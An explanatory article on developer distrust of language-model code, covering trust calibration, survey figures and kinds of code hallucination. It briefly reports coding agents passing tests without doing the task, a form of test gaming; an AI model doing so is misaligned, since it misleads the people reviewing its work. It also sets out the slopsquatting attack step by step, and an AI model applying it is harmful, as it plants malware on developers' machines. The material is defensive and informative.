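# Why Developers Distrust Code Written by Language Models

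## What does it mean to distrust generated code?

Generated code is source code (the text of a computer program) written by a language model. Most professional programmers now work with it, and many distrust it, meaning they doubt it will do what they need. Programmers doubted other people's code before language models existed. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, told an audience of computer scientists that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) quote the line in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, which reviews what software researchers mean by trust, and ask whether developers can really trust generated code or merely accept it.

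### How a language model writes code

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is, where a piece may be a word, part of a word or a bracket. Its makers train it on a large body of writing, including source code, by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the text that actually followed. To produce code, the software around the model gives it the request and any available code, picks one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often thousands of times. The makers later train the model further by rewarding it when its finished code passes checks, which pushes its predictions towards code that works.

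None of this proves that a particular piece of output is correct. If a package for handling dates might plausibly contain a function called "days_between", the model may write a call to it whether or not the function exists. A model can write a formal proof about its code for a separate program to check, but this is extra work that someone has to request.

Developers get generated code through completion, chat and coding agents. With completion, the editor suggests the rest of a line or function while the developer types. In a chat, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and copies the useful parts of the answer. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code and Codex Web among the agents that can look through a whole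 project, change it and submit the result for approval, with varying amounts of human direction. Developers have usually just read a completion when they accept it, whereas an agent may submit changes to a dozen files that nobody watched it make.

Today's language models are far more capable than the code completion tools of 2022. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported in January that the newest models could complete all but relatively few of its research and software tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes a model that helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

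### A small program and its parts

Suppose a town library lends books using a small program that two volunteers maintain. One part records loans, another holds the calendar of days the library is closed, another calculates late fees at 20 cents a day, and another emails reminders to members. Programmers call each part a module, which has its own job and is used by the other parts through agreed functions and data formats. The reminder module uses the calendar, so the calendar is one of its dependencies. The free package for date arithmetic that the volunteers downloaded is another. All the source files and the history of every change make up the codebase or repository.

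Library members complain about paying late fees for days when the library was closed, so a volunteer tells a coding agent to stop charging for those days. If a book due on a Friday comes back the following Monday and the library was closed on Sunday, the old program charges for three days, or 60 cents. The new one should charge only for Saturday and Monday, or 40 cents. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a case like this and compares its answer with the right one. Large projects keep thousands of tests and run them after every change.

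The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the existing code until a maintainer merges or closes it. The maintainer, here the other volunteer, decides what enters the project and keeps it working afterwards. Before deciding, the maintainer reads the change, which is called code review. Reviewers look for defects, but also for why the change takes the form it does and whether its tests are any good. Rahman and colleagues point out that reviewers have limited time and incomplete information even when a colleague wrote the code. With a colleague, they can at least go by past work and ask questions.

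### Does it run, does it do the job, does it fit?

The library's pull request could go wrong in different ways. If the agent has called "days_between" and the date package has no such function, the program stops with an error when it reaches that line, which makes the fault easy to find.

Suppose instead that the program runs, but subtracts every closed day since the member borrowed the book, when it should count only from the due date. If a two-week loan is returned three days late, on the Monday after its due date, the loan spans three Sundays. The program subtracts three closed days from the three late days and charges nothing, without reporting an error. The test that expects 40 cents catches the mistake, but only if somebody wrote it and gave it a realistic borrowing date.

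A change can do what the volunteer asked and still not fit the project. Suppose the agent gets the fee right, but does so by putting its own list of Sundays and public holidays in the fee module, although the project already has a calendar. Every test passes. Then a pipe bursts in February, and a volunteer enters a week's closure in the calendar. The reminder emails, which use the calendar, tell members they will owe nothing for that week, but the fee module charges them anyway.

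*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as one between functional adequacy, meaning that the output satisfies the task, and contextual groundedness, meaning that it rests on the project's real code, constraints and tools. Groundedness also rules out calls to functions that do not exist. The framework is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, but the distinction is useful because each failure needs a different kind of check. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an interview study, lists ways of checking a suggestion that earlier research found among programmers: reading it, running or testing it, using the editor's automatic checker, consulting the documentation, or seeing whether it looks familiar. Running the code shows whether it runs,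 and tests show whether it does the job in the cases they cover. Someone will notice the duplicate calendar only if they know that the project already has one or go looking for it.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare models, can likewise measure only part of what makes code good. In June 2026 the technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real tasks from public repositories, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, which sets demanding tasks and judges the answers by production standards. Because the tasks differ as well as the standards, the gap doesn't cleanly measure how often working code fails to fit the codebase. It is still a good reason to check what a benchmark counts as success before being reassured by a score.

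How much a failure matters depends on what the developer does with the code. Pranav V and colleagues imagine a small patch that fixes a failing test. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it can catch an error or a poor fit. If an agent commits the same patch unread, the main concern becomes how severe a failure could be, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks in use.

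### Trust and reliance

The usual terms for discussing trust in generated code come from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Applied to code, trust is a developer's belief, without certainty, that the code will do what is needed. Reliance is what the developer does with the code, whether that is using it, checking it, changing it or throwing it away.

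Trust influences whether people rely on a machine but doesn't determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use it, but circumstances limit whether people act on that intention. Two such circumstances are the operator's workload and confidence in doing the job by hand. Baltes and colleagues therefore object to software research, some of it from companies that sell coding tools, that treats the share of suggestions developers accept as a measure of trust. A deadline can raise that share without raising trust. Acceptance is also a poor guide to whether the code is kept. A study summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) found 82% acceptance of suggestions but only 52% retention in the final codebase.

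Developers may trust or distrust generated code, and in either case they may use it or not. Those who trust it and use it sometimes do so for lack of an alternative. One participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, released a feature written in Go, a programming language the participant had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another participant usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar library, which the study describes as trust by necessity.

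People can also trust a tool without using it. If the library raises its daily fee to 25 cents, the volunteer may be sure the agent could make the change and still type the new number by hand because writing the request would take longer. Lee and See allow for this case, in which the effort of using the automation outweighs the benefit.

Outsiders are puzzled when developers use tools they distrust. Baltes and colleagues take such use as evidence that adoption involves more than trust. The junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) used the tools heavily but trusted a result only after reviewing it. One of them would accept a simple sum on trust and test it later. Whether a developer who checks everything trusts the tool at all depends on the definition of trust. Many philosophers associate trust with not monitoring the other party, whereas the most common definition in psychology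 is a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party.

Finally, a developer may distrust generated code and keep it out of the product. Developers in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) were reluctant to let AI write code for codebases where a mistake could affect millions of customers. They would accept suggestions from the tool in that setting, but no code that went into the live product. The tools of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but this reasoning depends as much on the harm an error would do as on its likelihood, and better models don't reduce that harm.

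Developers' responses to a model's output often fall between using it and refusing it. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a participant doubted a link from ChatGPT and searched Google for the page instead. The link was correct, and the participant lost only a little time, but hesitating like this over every line of code would make the tool pointless.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

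Whether a developer's level of distrust is a mistake depends on how good the code is. Parasuraman and Riley set out terms for such mistakes in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who have to work with the result. An example would be a software manager ordering the team to merge agents' changes faster than anyone could read them.

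Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In both cases, trust did not match the system's actual capability. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the idea to AI tools that restructure existing code, expresses this mismatch as two inequalities: trust > trustworthiness for misuse and trust < trustworthiness for disuse. Because trustworthiness belongs to the tool and trust to the person, either can change without the other.

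Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. It has to match on each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose an agent gets 90 of every 100 small, self-contained functions right, but only 50 of every 100 changes that touch several modules. A developer who expects 70 out of 100 from both is right on average, assuming equal numbers of each, but will waste effort rechecking small functions and let through too many faulty larger changes. This developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

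The goal is for developers to rely on generated code only as much as it is reliable, which *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) contrasts with the goal of maximizing trust. Developers can trust the code too much or too little. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on AI inside code editors, cites studies in which users overestimated the reliability of generated code, and others in which developers rejected correct code because it was complex or lacked a usable explanation.

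Whether a rise in trust is good depends on the quality of the code. In the survey in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents who used the tools more tended to trust them somewhat more, though the correlation was weak. Heavy users may have learned what agents can do, or they may have grown complacent. They may also have trusted the tools from the start and used them more as a result.

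Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which makes distrust an error by definition. In everyday use, the word means only that someone doubts the code. A volunteer who doubts the library's new fee module, with its private list of holidays, rightly distrusts it in the everyday sense.

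## How many developers distrust generated code, and what reasons do they give?

In a 2025 survey, 46% of the 33,244 developers who answered a question about the accuracy of AI tools said they distrusted it, and 33% said they trusted it. A year later, the company that runs the survey announced that 87% had some level of trust, but most of the increase comes from a new question with new answer options. The reasons for the distrust are easier to establish than how common it is. In 2025, the problem developers reported most often was code that is almost right.

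### Stack Overflow's surveys from 2023 to 2025

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys developers every year and has asked about AI tools since 2023. About 89,000 people took part in 2023, 65,000 in 2024, 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026, though many skip individual questions. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

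Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers how much they trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools in their development work. Of those who responded, 45.7% distrusted it (26.1% somewhat and 19.6% highly), 32.7% trusted it (29.6% somewhat and 3.1% highly), and 21.6% took neither side. These figures are only an approximate guide to trust in generated code, because developers also use AI tools to look things up and write documentation.

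Trust was higher in 2024, at 43%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Distrust that year was 31%, according to *Stack Overflow*, Shein's (2025) report for the news site TechRepublic. Stack Overflow announced the change in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*.

More than a year later, Stack Overflow noted in its look back that the 2025 question had a new neutral answer, which redistributed the responses. A neutral answer should draw people away from both sides, so it could explain some of the fall in trust but not the 15-point rise in distrust. The 2024 figures also leave 26% of respondents who neither trusted nor distrusted the tools, so there seems to have been some way to avoid taking sides that year too. Trust probably did fall, at least among the people who take this survey. Over the same period, the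 share with a favourable view of AI tools in general dropped from 72.0% to 59.7%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%.

Stack Overflow has published three versions of its 2025 trust figure. The answers in the survey's table add up to 33%, the blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, and the 2026 results page gives 31% for 2025. The 29% may include only the "somewhat trust" answers. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33%. The 33% figure is the one to use because the table shows which answers it includes.

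### Did trust rise in 2026?

For the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow (2026) changed the question to "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and replaced the scale with a list of circumstances. The 14,304 respondents answered as follows:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
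| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company added up the first four rows, got 87%, and called it "a huge increase from 31% last year". But those rows include people who trust AI only with low-risk work, and many of them would surely have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, as might some of the 48%. For example, the library volunteer who merges an agent's change to the late fees only after the test has returned 40 cents could reasonably have answered "somewhat distrust" when asked in 2025 about the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, with the same habits and opinions, the volunteer would choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and count towards the increase.

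Whether trust rose or fell depends on which answers count as trust. If only the first two rows count, it fell from 33% to 23%. It rose to 71% if those who trust what they can easily verify are included. 12% do not trust AI for most tasks, or 29% with the low-risk group added, compared with 46% who distrusted it in 2025. The answers compared are not equivalent in any of these cases.

The respondents also differed. In 2026, almost nobody chose the answer for people who don't use AI. In 2025, 33,244 people answered the question about trust, but only about 26,400 said they used AI tools, so roughly a fifth of the answers came from non-users. Excluding them would raise the 2025 figure, but not by enough to make the two years comparable. Even if none of the non-users trusted AI, only about 41% of the users did.

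Both surveys also asked how favourably developers viewed using AI tools in their work, and this question is a better test because its wording and answer choices barely changed. Favourable views rose from 59.7% to 62.0%, and unfavourable ones from 20.4% to 21.5%. The "very favourable" group grew more, from 22.9% to 31.6%. Developers can like a tool without trusting its output, but if trust had nearly tripled, favourable views should have risen by more than 2.3 points. Trust may well have risen in 2026, since the tools certainly improved, but Stack Overflow's figures can't establish that it did.

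Unlike the old question, the 2026 one captures how conditional the trust is. Almost half of respondents say their trust depends on the output being easy to check, and only one in fifteen would trust it for important decisions. Their use of the tools fits this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI have it generate code in areas they already know, where they can most easily spot mistakes. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers already use.

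### What "96% do not fully trust" means

The other figure that articles about generated code often cite is 96%, from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks source code automatically, so it benefits when customers worry about their code. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work within the past year. Most wrote code, but 15% only managed people who did.

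Sonar asked respondents how far they agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Four per cent agreed completely. The other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed and people who had no opinion. It would include a developer who thinks generated code is right 95 times out of 100 as well as one who thinks it is nearly always wrong. Sonar gives no matching figure for code written by colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether respondents trust generated code less than their colleagues' code.

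Coverage often drops the word "fully". BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* turns "do not fully trust" into "do not trust", which is a much stronger finding. Sonar's own product marketing manager, Ekaterina Okuneva, calls the number "staggering" and recommends checking tools, including SonarQube. In *The AI trust gap*, she says teams are increasingly adopting such tools. The report also states that developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to blame AI for more frequent outages. The shares are 7% of non-users and 4% of users, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

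Other questions in the same survey are more informative because they ask for a comparison or describe a particular fault. Of the respondents, 38% said reviewing generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. A larger share, 61%, agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. That figure may be somewhat inflated, since people tend to agree with survey statements, and 82% of the same respondents also agreed that AI helps them code faster, although both can be true.

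In November 2026 Sonar published the next edition, the *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*. Its headline is that AI writes 65% of committed code (code saved into a project's history) and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. The previous edition put the share of code that AI had generated or significantly assisted at 42%, and its respondents expected that share to reach 65% only in 2027. The 76% describes a shortage of time more than a lack of trust. A developer could think well of every change an agent submits and still be unable to read them all, so this figure can't show whether trust has risen or fallen since the 96%.

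### The reasons developers give

In an early study, *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, Liang, Yang and Myers (2023) surveyed 410 developers. They asked why people did not use the tools, which is not quite the same as asking why they distrusted them. The most important reasons were that the code did not meet requirements for what it did or for qualities such as performance, and that developers had trouble getting the tool to produce the output they wanted. These tools mostly completed lines and functions as the developer typed.

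The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was about code that nearly worked. Respondents could select every problem they had encountered when using AI tools. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% selected "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging generated code is more time-consuming. Smaller shares had become less confident in their own problem-solving (20%) or found it hard to understand how or why the code works (16.3%). Only 4% had encountered no problems.

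These numbers have also been misreported. Stack Overflow's own blog post swapped them, attaching the 45% to almost-right solutions and the 66% to developers who spend more time fixing them. The Decoder likewise reported that most developers spend more time fixing generated code than they expected, but in the survey, fewer than half complained about debugging time. The 66% includes anyone who has run into almost-right code, whether once in a year of daily use or every morning.

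Sonar asked about many of the same things in different ways. The table compares the two surveys. "Very concerned" includes those who said "extremely". Where a Sonar figure is a range, one end is for companies with more than 1,000 employees and the other is for companies with up to 200.

| Reason | Stack Overflow, 2025 | Sonar, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 66% have met almost-right solutions | 61% agree that code often looks correct but isn't reliable; 43–44% are very concerned about correctness |
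| Effort of checking | 45% say debugging generated code takes longer | 38% say reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code |
| Understanding the code | 16% find it hard to see how or why the code works | 53–56% are very concerned that their team will understand its codebase less |
| Security | Not among the listed problems | 47% are very concerned about new or subtle vulnerabilities |
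| Missing project knowledge | Not among the listed problems | 43% are very concerned that tools lack context about their project |

Developers report wrong output more often than any other problem they have experienced. But when Sonar asked what worries them, correctness ranked sixth, behind leaks of sensitive data, loss of understanding, fading skills and two kinds of security flaw. This is probably because developers expect to catch ordinary mistakes. If generated code calls a date function that doesn't exist, the developer sees the error and loses five minutes. A security hole can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and a team may not realise that it no longer understands its own program until the program breaks.

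The second reason is the effort of checking, which is largely a consequence of the first complaint. When code is almost right, someone has to read all of it to find the part that is wrong, whereas perfect or obviously broken code would need little review. Developers who distrust generated code often seem to object to that work as much as to the mistakes. In Sonar's survey, 59% rated the effort they spend on reviewing, testing and correcting AI output as moderate or substantial. Surveys are poorly suited to measuring how many minutes this takes.

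Sonar's respondents were most concerned about exposing company or customer data, with 57% very concerned. Counting this as a security complaint would rank security higher, but the risk comes from what developers type into a tool or let it read, and would exist even if the generated code were flawless. It is a reason to be careful with the tool's maker. Vulnerabilities are a concern about the code itself, and 44% were very concerned about severe ones. When Stack Overflow asked 28,930 people about AI agents, 87% were concerned about accuracy and 81% about the security and privacy of data, the same order as in the complaints about code.

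Some developers distrust generated code because they want to understand their own code, and the figures for this reason vary the most. Few of Stack Overflow's respondents found generated code hard to follow, yet 61% said that even if AI could do most coding tasks, they would still ask another person when they wanted to understand something fully. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a more recent LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This figure needs the same caution as Sonar's 96%, because the other 74% may include many who were fairly confident, and because CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The question is still useful because it compares generated code with human code.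 The developer who released a feature in Go without being able to judge the language is the clearest example of someone not understanding their own code.

Missing project knowledge may matter more than its ranking suggests. Between 40% and 43% of Sonar's respondents, depending on company size, agreed that AI makes complex tasks harder because it lacks context or understanding. Among those who used AI for each task, 62% found it very or extremely effective for creating new projects made mostly of generated code, 55% for help with new code in general, and 42% for adding to or updating existing code, which depends most on knowing what is already there. Stack Overflow's survey may also count some complaints about missing project knowledge as wrong output, because a developer whose tool has duplicated the project's calendar of closed days may well describe the result as "almost right".

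Both companies asked people to choose from lists of problems and worries instead of asking directly why they distrust generated code, so a reason missing from the lists was unlikely to rank high. I am fairly confident that wrong output ranks first and checking second, but the order of the other three depends heavily on how the items were worded.

### What the logs of accepted suggestions add

Companies that run coding tools also record which suggestions developers accept. *CodeCompose* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) reports on a completion tool inside Meta that made 4.5 million suggestions in 15 days. Developers accepted only 22% of them, but 91.5% of their feedback about the tool was positive, so rejecting a suggestion doesn't necessarily mean that a developer distrusts the tool.

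A developer may reject a suggestion because the code was wrong, because it was right but not what they had in mind, or because they had already finished typing the line. A log would record all of these as the same event, so it can't distinguish between the two main reasons that Liang and colleagues collected. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because developers later change or remove much of the code they accept. Logs record what developers do with generated code better than surveys do, but researchers have to ask developers for their reasons.

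### Do experienced developers distrust it more?

Stack Overflow and Sonar give opposite answers on whether distrust rises with experience. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, it rose slightly: 43.2% of developers with one to five years of work experience distrusted the accuracy of AI output, compared with 47.4% of those with more than ten. Trust was 34.1% in the less experienced group and 31.1% in the more experienced one. People still learning to code were the most trusting, at 37.4%, down from 49.1% the year before. Stack Overflow correctly called experienced developers "the most cautious", but the difference was only a few points.

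Sonar found much larger gaps in the other direction. Among developers with up to ten years of experience, 66% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more. The less experienced group was also more likely to say that reviewing generated code takes more effort than reviewing human code (40% against 29%) and that missing context makes complex tasks harder (47% against 31%).

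The difference between the surveys may come partly from who took part. Sonar admitted only people who had used AI at work in the past year, which excludes experienced developers who avoid it. Stack Overflow included them, and in 2025, 16.5% of its most experienced group neither used AI tools nor planned to, compared with 12.3% of its early-career group. The surveys also asked different questions. Stack Overflow asked for an overall judgment of accuracy, while Sonar asked whether people agreed with specific complaints, and those who use the tools more have more chances to run into each problem. Sonar's less experienced respondents estimated that 45% of the code they committed was AI-assisted, compared with 40% for the most experienced.

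Sonar suggests that senior developers choose more carefully what to use the tools for, or feel able to catch mistakes before they do harm. Either explanation would fit the figures, but Sonar tested neither. The figures do rule out a simple split between trusting juniors and suspicious seniors. Less experienced developers complained more about unreliable code, but they also reported a larger average productivity gain (40% against 32%), and more of them rated the tools effective for changing existing code.

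### Who answers these surveys

These percentages describe only the people who answered. Anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey, and the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The percentages could therefore be off by more than the half a point or so that chance would cause in a random sample of 33,244 answers.

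The developers who volunteer for Stack Overflow's survey may be unusually sceptical, because they still visit a site where humans answer programming questions when many others ask a language model instead. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. Developers who have handed most of their work to agents have less reason to visit the site and see the survey invitation. Sonar's sample leans the other way, since it includes no one who avoids AI altogether.

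Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in low trust in AI. It licenses what it calls verified technical knowledge to companies that build AI, and its 2025 blog post described an emerging role for the site as a human-verified source of truth for generated code. It is therefore a little surprising that the company announced such a large rise in trust in 2026.

The Solidity Developer Survey 2025 gives some support to Stack Overflow's 2025 figure. It covered a smaller, more specialised group of people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain, where a mistake can lose money directly. Of its respondents, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output, almost the same share as in Stack Overflow's survey. The match may be a coincidence, because these respondents also volunteered and have more reason than most to be careful. Comparisons within one survey are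 safer than any of these totals. If Stack Overflow attracts sceptics, they probably inflate both the 66% who have met almost-right code and the 45% who find debugging it slower, but they are less likely to have changed which share is larger.

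## What goes wrong in generated code, and how often?

In 2025, two-thirds of developers reported getting code that was almost right. Such code can be wrong in at least 87 ways, by one recent count. Some faults stop the program at once, while others let it run and give wrong answers. The error rate depends on the model, the task and the kind of fault. When five models from late 2025 and early 2026 named packages in their code, between 3.6% and 5.0% of those packages did not exist. Tests catch many other faults, but an agent can pass a test without doing the task. In one set of trials, the best current model cheated in under 1% of runs and the worst in more than half.

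### Kinds of code hallucination

A code hallucination is generated code that refers to something that does not exist, or that contradicts the request, known facts or the project's own code. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes hallucinations in general as conflicting with the input, established facts or the model's previous output. In programming, conflicts with the project's existing files matter at least as much as conflicts with previous output. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) notes that some researchers use the term more broadly, for any generated code that doesn't work.

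The examples below are in Python, where the computer ignores anything after a # sign. Suppose a library volunteer asks for a list of overdue loans with the longest overdue first, and the model writes this:

```python
overdue.sort(key=lambda loan: loan.due_date, reverse=True)
```

The code conflicts with the request, because "reverse=True" puts the latest due date first and the most overdue items at the bottom. Python runs the line without raising an error. A test will catch the mistake only if it checks the order of the list.

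Conflicts with facts about a language or library can be loud or silent:

```python
days = due_date.days_between(return_date)  # no such function
loans = loans.append(new_loan)             # pandas dropped this in 2023
closed = (day.weekday() == 0)              # meant Sunday, but 0 is Monday
```

The first line calls an invented function. The second worked for years in pandas, a popular library for handling tables, until version 2.0 removed the function. Plenty of older code still contains it, so a model trained on that code may well reproduce it. Both lines stop the program with an error. The third line runs, but it waives a public library's late fees for Mondays instead of Sundays, when the library is closed. The equivalent JavaScript function returns 0 for Sunday, so the model may have mixed up the two languages' conventions.

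Code can also conflict with the rest of the project:

```python
closed = calendar.is_closed(day)  # the project calls it closed_on
loan.fee = 0.40                   # the project stores fees in cents
```

The first line fails when it runs. The second stores a fee of less than half a cent, and the reminder module emails that figure to the member. Such conflicts become more likely as a project grows, because the model may not have read the file that sets the convention.

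How soon a loud fault appears depends on the language. A Java or Rust compiler translates the whole program before it runs and rejects calls to functions that don't exist. Python normally detects such a call only when it reaches that line. If the call to "days_between" is in the code that handles lost books, it may cause no trouble until the program has to process a lost book. Automatic checkers can find many of these calls without running the program.

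A compiler can't detect that the volunteer wanted the oldest loans first. It could reject the 40-cent mistake only if the project had declared that fees must be whole numbers. Otherwise, finding a silent fault takes a test with the right expected answer or a reader who knows what the code should do.

### Invented package names

A package hallucination is a reference to a package that doesn't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts packages that belong to a different programming language's collection. Most Python packages come from the public registry PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from npm. When a developer types "pip install" and a name, the computer downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. If PyPI has no package by that name, the command fails and the developer loses little time.

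The same mistake becomes dangerous if someone registers the name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can upload a package and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attack works like this:

1. The attacker puts many programming questions to a popular model and collects the package names in its answers that no registry contains.
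2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a similar one, a related question and gets code that uses the name.
4. The developer runs the install command. It now succeeds, because the package exists.
5. The attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of those names, a tactic security researchers call slopsquatting. Installing the package then succeeds instead of producing an error, and checking whether the package exists no longer reveals the mistake.

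The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly, because an attacker gains nothing from a name that never appears again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each another ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A model computes the same probabilities each time it gets the same text, so a name that is very likely in one run stays very likely in later runs. Always picking the most likely next piece of text wouldn't solve the problem, because that piece may belong to the invented name.

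An early trial showed that people install such packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", although the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado then uploaded a harmless package under the wrong name, and it drew 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Automated systems that copy the registry account for some downloads of any package, so the number of people misled by a model was probably lower.

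Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often generated code names packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They identified the packages each sample needed by reading its install commands and by asking the model that wrote it, then checked the names against lists from the Python and JavaScript package registries. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were of packages that didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for models that anyone could download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

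In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that don't exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention. The share of answers affected was higher for Python questions, at 3.9% to 5.9%, than for JavaScript questions, at about 1% or less.

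Churilov's first figures were about a quarter higher, partly because earlier versions of the study counted some correct imports as hallucinations when a Python package's name in the code differed from its name in the registry. For example, a program that contains "import yaml" needs a package called PyYAML. In November 2026 Churilov removed these miscounted imports and checked every remaining name against the live registries.

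Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. A team that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code private therefore has more reason to distrust package names than a team that uses a large commercial model.

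Attackers have registered few of the invented names so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the five models Churilov tested, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. The other 24 are not necessarily attacks, because researchers and defenders also reserve such names. All five models invented 104 of the names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

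These counts leave out names that someone had registered before the test, because the studies treat any package that exists as real. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small models already belonged to low-quality packages or lookalikes on PyPI, though some of its prompts were designed to bait the models. Churilov tested the models without tools, whereas a coding agent that runs the install command will see it fail and can look for the right package, unless an attacker has already registered the name.

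### The faults developers find in practice

Invented packages are easy to count because a registry shows whether each package exists. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) looks at what else goes wrong, using faults that developers blamed on AI tools. The researchers searched the public history of GitHub, where programmers store and share projects, for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 changes made between January 2022 and October 2025, and inspection confirmed that 230 of them fixed generated code.

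They also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared, all containing an apology from the model, and found 453 exchanges about a visible fault in the code. Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools. From all this they derived 87 types of fault in eight categories. The table leaves out the user interface category.

| Category | Share of faults | Example |
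|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 38.8% | Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically when nobody had asked for it |
| Build, compilation and static errors | about 25% | A call to a function that does not exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 11.8% | A second version of a component the project already had |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 6.1% | The wrong version of a library |
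| Performance | 4.2% | A tool set up to scan the whole project when it needed only the web pages |
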